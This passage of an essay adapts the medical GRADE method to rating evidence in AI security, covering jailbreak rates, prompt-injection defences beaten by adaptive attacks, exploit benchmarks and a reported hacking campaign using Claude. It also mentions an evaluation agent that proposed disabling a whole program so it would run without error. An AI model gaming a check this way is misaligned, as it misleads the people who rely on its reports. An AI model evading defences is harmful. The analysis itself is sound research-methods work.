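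| Indirectness | The trial's patients differ from the ones a doctor treats | Researchers test a small open model as a proxy for a commercial one |
| Imprecision | Few patients or few events | Few attempts or few test items |
| Publication bias | Companies don't publish unfavourable trials | Authors leave out failed runs or some of the models |

An unchecked language model judge has the same fault as the swelling scale. A small number of attempts is also easy to translate, as imprecision. Schünemann and colleagues mention 400 events as a rule of thumb for adequate precision, and the one-day exploit study had 13 successes.

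Indirectness takes more care to grade because a study can use a proxy for the outcome as well as for the model. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, distinguish three results that papers call a successful attack on an agent: a change in the model's response, a change in the agent's plan or chosen action, and a verifiable change in an outside system, such as an unauthorised payment. A study that measures only the model's response is indirect evidence about payments.

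GRADE can even be applied to a single verified attack. Studies without a comparison group normally get a very low rating, but Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, make an exception for harms that hardly ever occur without the treatment. Among more than 97,000 people in a colonoscopy study they cite, 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Bowels almost never perforate spontaneously, so the study gives high-certainty evidence without a comparison group. The same reasoning applies to an agent that returns an administrator's password, because nobody produces one by accident. It doesn't apply to the OpenSSL crash, because the program also crashed without the flaw.

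The scheme's starting level is also of little use in AI security. A researcher can easily send the same request to the same model with and without an attack, so nearly every laboratory study would start at high, including the ones that later failed.

GRADE also doesn't penalise a result for being the only one. Schünemann and colleagues tell graders to record "none" under inconsistency when a single study covers an outcome, because inconsistency means disagreement between studies. In medicine, graders often mark down a lone trial for other reasons, such as too few patients. In AI security, a lone study can include thousands of attempts and still have a mistake in its judge, so the lack of independent replication has to count as a separate reason to lower the rating.

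The most serious failure is that attackers respond to defences. None of the 2,821 passengers in the stocking trials had a blood clot in the lung, and Schünemann and colleagues allow a high rating for that finding if the trials looked for such clots properly. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. Blood clots don't study the stockings and look for a way around them. MELON and PIGuard also had perfect records against the fixed attack on AgentDojo, and then adaptive attacks beat them in 89% and 71% of cases. (Medicine has a partial counterpart in bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics, but bacteria don't read the trial report.)

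A grader might treat this as indirectness, because the attackers in the test differ from those a company will face. In medicine, a better trial can reduce indirectness by recruiting the right patients, but no security test can include attackers who will start work only after the defence is published. A rating for a defence should therefore have a date and list the adaptive attacks the defence survived.

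### Checklists for reporting

Computer scientists have mostly graded how completely a paper reports its work, which is narrower than grading the certainty of its evidence. In *Establishing a Baseline for Measuring Advancement in the Science of Security*, Carver, Burcham and colleagues (2016) wrote rubrics for scoring the papers of the 2015 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Each kind of study has its own rubric, so a proof doesn't lose marks for lacking a sample size. A follow-up, *Characterizing Scientific Reporting in Security Literature* (2017), covered the papers of two more conferences. Many of these papers didn't state their research objectives or the threats to their validity, and few were replications.

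In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues scored studies of how people might misuse openly released models on six steps, including whether the study established what people could already do without the model. They concluded that existing research didn't show how much risk the models added. Rohlf disputed the one-day exploit study over the same question, because an agent that retrieves a public exploit adds little to what a search engine offers.

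The most detailed recent standard concerns model reports, the documents in which developers describe the safety tests of a new model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts. It covers tests of whether a model knows things that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

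1. The threat that the test is relevant to, the results that would count as worrying or reassuring, and a sample question.
2. The number and type of questions, and how people or a model graded the answers.
3. The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts and tools used to get the model's best performance.
4. Average or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
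5. How people did on the same test, or another comparison if no human score makes sense.
6. The conclusion about risk, what result would have overturned it, and any notable disagreement about it.

STREAM lets a developer leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body and publishes that body's statement. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could therefore get full marks for honestly reporting a useless test.

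*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. At least one report met 16 of the 23 fully or partly, but no single test met nearly that many. The best-reported tests met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of the prompts and tools, or a description of a result that would have overturned its conclusions.

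A missing detail can make a result misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the test's developer, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the version it used but didn't explain how that choice might affect the result.

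Baek and colleagues go furthest in separating reporting from truth. They reviewed 66 studies of AI agent security and examined 22 that had released at least one artefact, recording whether each had published code, attack prompts, data or evaluation scripts. They gave no overall score, and they state that an available artefact may be incomplete, may not run and may never have led to a successful reproduction. In their table, only 7 of the 22 studies tested a defence, and they warn that this count doesn't show whether the attacks were adaptive.

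Readers can't tell from the table which of the 22 studies to believe, but they can look up whether the judge is available for inspection. An overall score, such as 6 out of 10, would hide that.

### Language models as graders

Heye and colleagues built a three-stage system to help artefact committees. First, a small open model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, reads the paper and the artefact's instructions and rates how reproducible the work seems. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then tries to install and run the code. Finally, the small model looks for signs of common mistakes in the study's design. They compared the system's results with human judgements, including those from the 2023 audit of 744 papers.

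The first two stages together correctly classified whether the code ran for 72.2% of 126 papers. Always predicting failure would have been slightly more accurate, because the code of 73.8% of the papers didn't run. The system classified the code of 20 papers as running, and the auditors agreed about 9 of them.

The first stage is the real test of grading from text, and it did much worse, with an accuracy of 43% on 130 papers. Heye and colleagues emphasise that it approved nearly 95% of the papers whose code ran (53 of 56), but it also approved 71 of the 74 whose code didn't run. The likelihood ratio of an approval is therefore 0.946/0.959, or about 0.99, so a reader learns almost nothing from one. Rejections aren't informative either, since three of the six rejected papers had code that ran. Heye and colleagues set the threshold low to avoid discarding good papers, and a stricter one might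 better separate papers whose code runs from the rest.

On its own, the agent set up working environments for 28% of the 82 artefacts that the auditors had been able to run. It also reported success on 46 that the auditors had been unable to run. Some of these successes may be real, because an agent can fix a missing package that an auditor gave up on. But in one run during development, the agent proposed disabling the entire program so that it would finish without an error. As with the exploit scripts that Chen audited, somebody needed to check that a program that ran had also worked.

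The third stage's results look far better. It used a catalogue of ten pitfalls in security research, which its authors had marked by hand in 30 papers. Heye and colleagues had too few examples of two pitfalls to train on, and on another the system did little better than guessing. On the other seven, its accuracy was between 90% and 100%, and its F1 score was at least 0.92. However, they used 10 of the 30 papers to set the system up, leaving only 20 for testing. Even 18 correct answers out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 70% to 97%.

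Sample size probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the stages. The people who marked the pitfalls had worked mainly from what the papers said, so the model was reproducing their judgments from the same text. The human reviewers had mostly marked the pitfall it couldn't detect as "unclear from text". Whether code runs depends on things outside the text, such as whether a software package is still available. A stronger model would be better at fixing code and perhaps at reading papers, but it still couldn't find those facts in a PDF.

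A grade based only on a paper's text can measure how completely the paper reports its work, and it can lower confidence when the paper reveals a fault, such as SABRE's impossible accuracies. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence, because faults in the code, like SABRE's, don't appear in the paper. Authors can also learn what the grader looks for, and a language model could write up a flawed experiment in a paper that meets every item on a checklist.

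### Four publications graded by one procedure

GRADE needs only a few changes to work for AI security. The version below keeps its four levels and most of its reasons for raising or lowering a rating, replaces randomisation with repeatability, and adds rules for repeats and adaptive attacks.

1. Write down the exact claim and the systems it covers.
2. Start at high if the claim rests on an experiment that others could run again, and at low if it rests on an account of a one-time event.
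3. Lower the rating by one level, or two for a very serious fault, for each of these: an unreliable judge, an indirect test, too few attempts, missing results.
4. For an experiment, lower it one level if no independent team has repeated it or if a repeat disagrees. A repeat of a defence counts only if it includes strong adaptive attacks.
5. Raise it one level if the claimant had reason to prefer the opposite result, and one level if a separate party's records agree.
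6. If somebody has verified a counterexample within the threat model, mark a defence claim as false.

The table applies these rules to a jailbreak rate, a defence, the exploit benchmark that Chen audited, and Anthropic's report on the 2025 spying campaign. The last column gives a rating that another careful person could defend. Anthropic's report has two rows because its two claims deserve different ratings.

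| Claim | Start | Changes | Rating | Another grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young's version of TEMPEST works on 83.9% of requests to ten models | High | −1 judge, −1 no independent repeat | Low | Moderate |
| Progent keeps attack success on AgentDojo to a few per cent, even against attackers who know how it works | High | −1 indirect test, −1 weak adaptive attack | Low | Moderate |
| A language model exploited about 70% of 102 known flaws | High | −2 judge, −1 audit disagrees | Very low | Low |
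| Hackers used Claude in real intrusions | Low | +1 against Anthropic's interest | Moderate | Low |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in those intrusions | Low | −1 unpublished counting rule | Very low | Very low |

Young's rate comes from 1,000 requests, so sampling error alone gives a range of only about 81% to 86%. But the second judge's stricter count would put the rate near 75%, and the first judge had also written the attacks. Another grader might accept the original Tempest study as an independent repeat, since a different team reported similar rates on other models. The evidence rating also depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim were that the attack works on most requests, either judge's count would support it, and the rating would rise to moderate. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the choice of what to rate as a separate step.

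Progent's judge is a set of programmed checks, so it doesn't lower the grade. Both reductions come from the outside test by Narisetty and colleagues, which used a small, weak model and a single handwritten attack that did worse than the fixed ones. A second grader could reply that the choice of model matters less because ordinary code enforces Progent's rules. That is a fair reason for a moderate grade but not a high one, since a language model writes the rules. Step 6 rules out any claim that MELON stops adaptive attacks, so the same debate doesn't arise there.

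Taking two levels off the exploit benchmark's rating is better justified than taking off one, because the judge's success message was almost worthless as evidence. A lenient grader would consider the judge less unreliable and take off only one level, since Chen's audit left about 50 of the 71 claimed successes unresolved.

A grader who thinks the publicity helped to sell Claude as a defensive tool would leave the claim about the intrusions at low. The two graders should agree on the 80 to 90% figure, since neither knows how it was counted. The claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would rate higher under the same rules. It starts at low, gains a level because OpenAI had reason to wish it untrue, and reaches high because Hugging Face's account agrees.

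Such differences persist in medicine too. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that set different thresholds for calling a study's overall risk of bias high. One required a single bad item, another two out of seven and another three out of eight. They doubt that anyone will ever settle which threshold is right, though they consider a threshold above two questionable. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* concedes that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently, and says the method offers a transparent framework.

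Reviewers can reduce differences in their ratings by working separately first. Reed and colleagues had two analysts judge most tests independently, discussed disagreements among all three authors, and voted on the few that remained. They then sent their judgements to the companies, which could object. This procedure can catch careless readings, but it can't settle questions such as whether testing TEMPEST on new models counts as repeating the original study. The list of reasons is the useful result, because a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the rating.

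### Objections to grading

A single rating can hide a fatal weakness behind several strengths. Suppose a claim is true only if five conditions hold, such as the judge being sound and the count of runs being complete. A grader thinks four of them are 95% likely and the fifth only 20%. The average is 80%, but if the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is $0.95^4 \times 0.2$, or about 16%. Checklists that add up points have this problem, because a paper can earn points for its sample question and its confidence intervals while its judge is worthless.

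GRADE ratings mostly go down, so a large sample doesn't restore the levels lost to a faulty judge. But one very serious fault lowers a rating by two levels, and so do two modest faults, so a claim with a broken judge can get the same low rating as one that is only a little imprecise and a little indirect. Printing the reasons beside each rating solves this for readers who look at them. Baek and colleagues' alternative, publishing the separate findings without a rating, prevents the problem altogether, but someone who has to choose a defence will still combine the findings, perhaps without noticing which one decided the choice. A published rule lets others see how the findings were combined.

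The other main objection is political. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that if regulators demand very strong evidence before they act, they will neglect the risks that are hardest to study. This could happen under the grading procedure above. Incidents start with a low rating, and the company concerned may be the only one with the records that could raise it. New dangers have few studies and even fewer replications, so a legislator who acted only on high ratings would almost never act on a new danger in time.

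GRADE's answer is to separate how certain the evidence is from what people should do about it. According to *Core GRADE 7*, a strong recommendation is appropriate when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones. If a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ should the claim be true, it is worth taking when the probability $p$ that the claim is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

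A company that could avoid a $1 million loss by spending $20,000 on faster patching should do so if it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the patching would prevent the loss. A claim rated low certainty can easily be more likely than that, so a low rating is not by itself a reason to do nothing. This calculation leaves out partial protection and side effects, and the costs of a law are much harder to estimate.

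Readers can also mistake a low rating for a finding that the claim is false, as Help Net Security did with AISI's uncertainty about hardened networks. Any rating of a warning should therefore include a sentence on what would follow if the warning were true.

The standard should also apply to claims that AI systems are safe. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the tobacco industry spent decades defending its products with flawed research. A developer's claim that its safeguards work is a defence claim, and it would rate no better than many of the warnings unless outsiders had tested the safeguards with strong attacks. Regulators who ask for strong evidence only from those who warn are giving developers the benefit of the doubt.

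Casper and colleagues want regulators to make producing the missing evidence a first aim. Grading can help because each reason for lowering a rating is a gap that somebody could fill. Anthropic could publish its counting rule for the 80 to 90% figure, and an outside team could attack Progent with an automated search on a stronger model. Requiring developers to keep logs and admit outside testers would cost much less than restricting the models themselves, so by the formula above a regulator could justify these requirements on weaker evidence.
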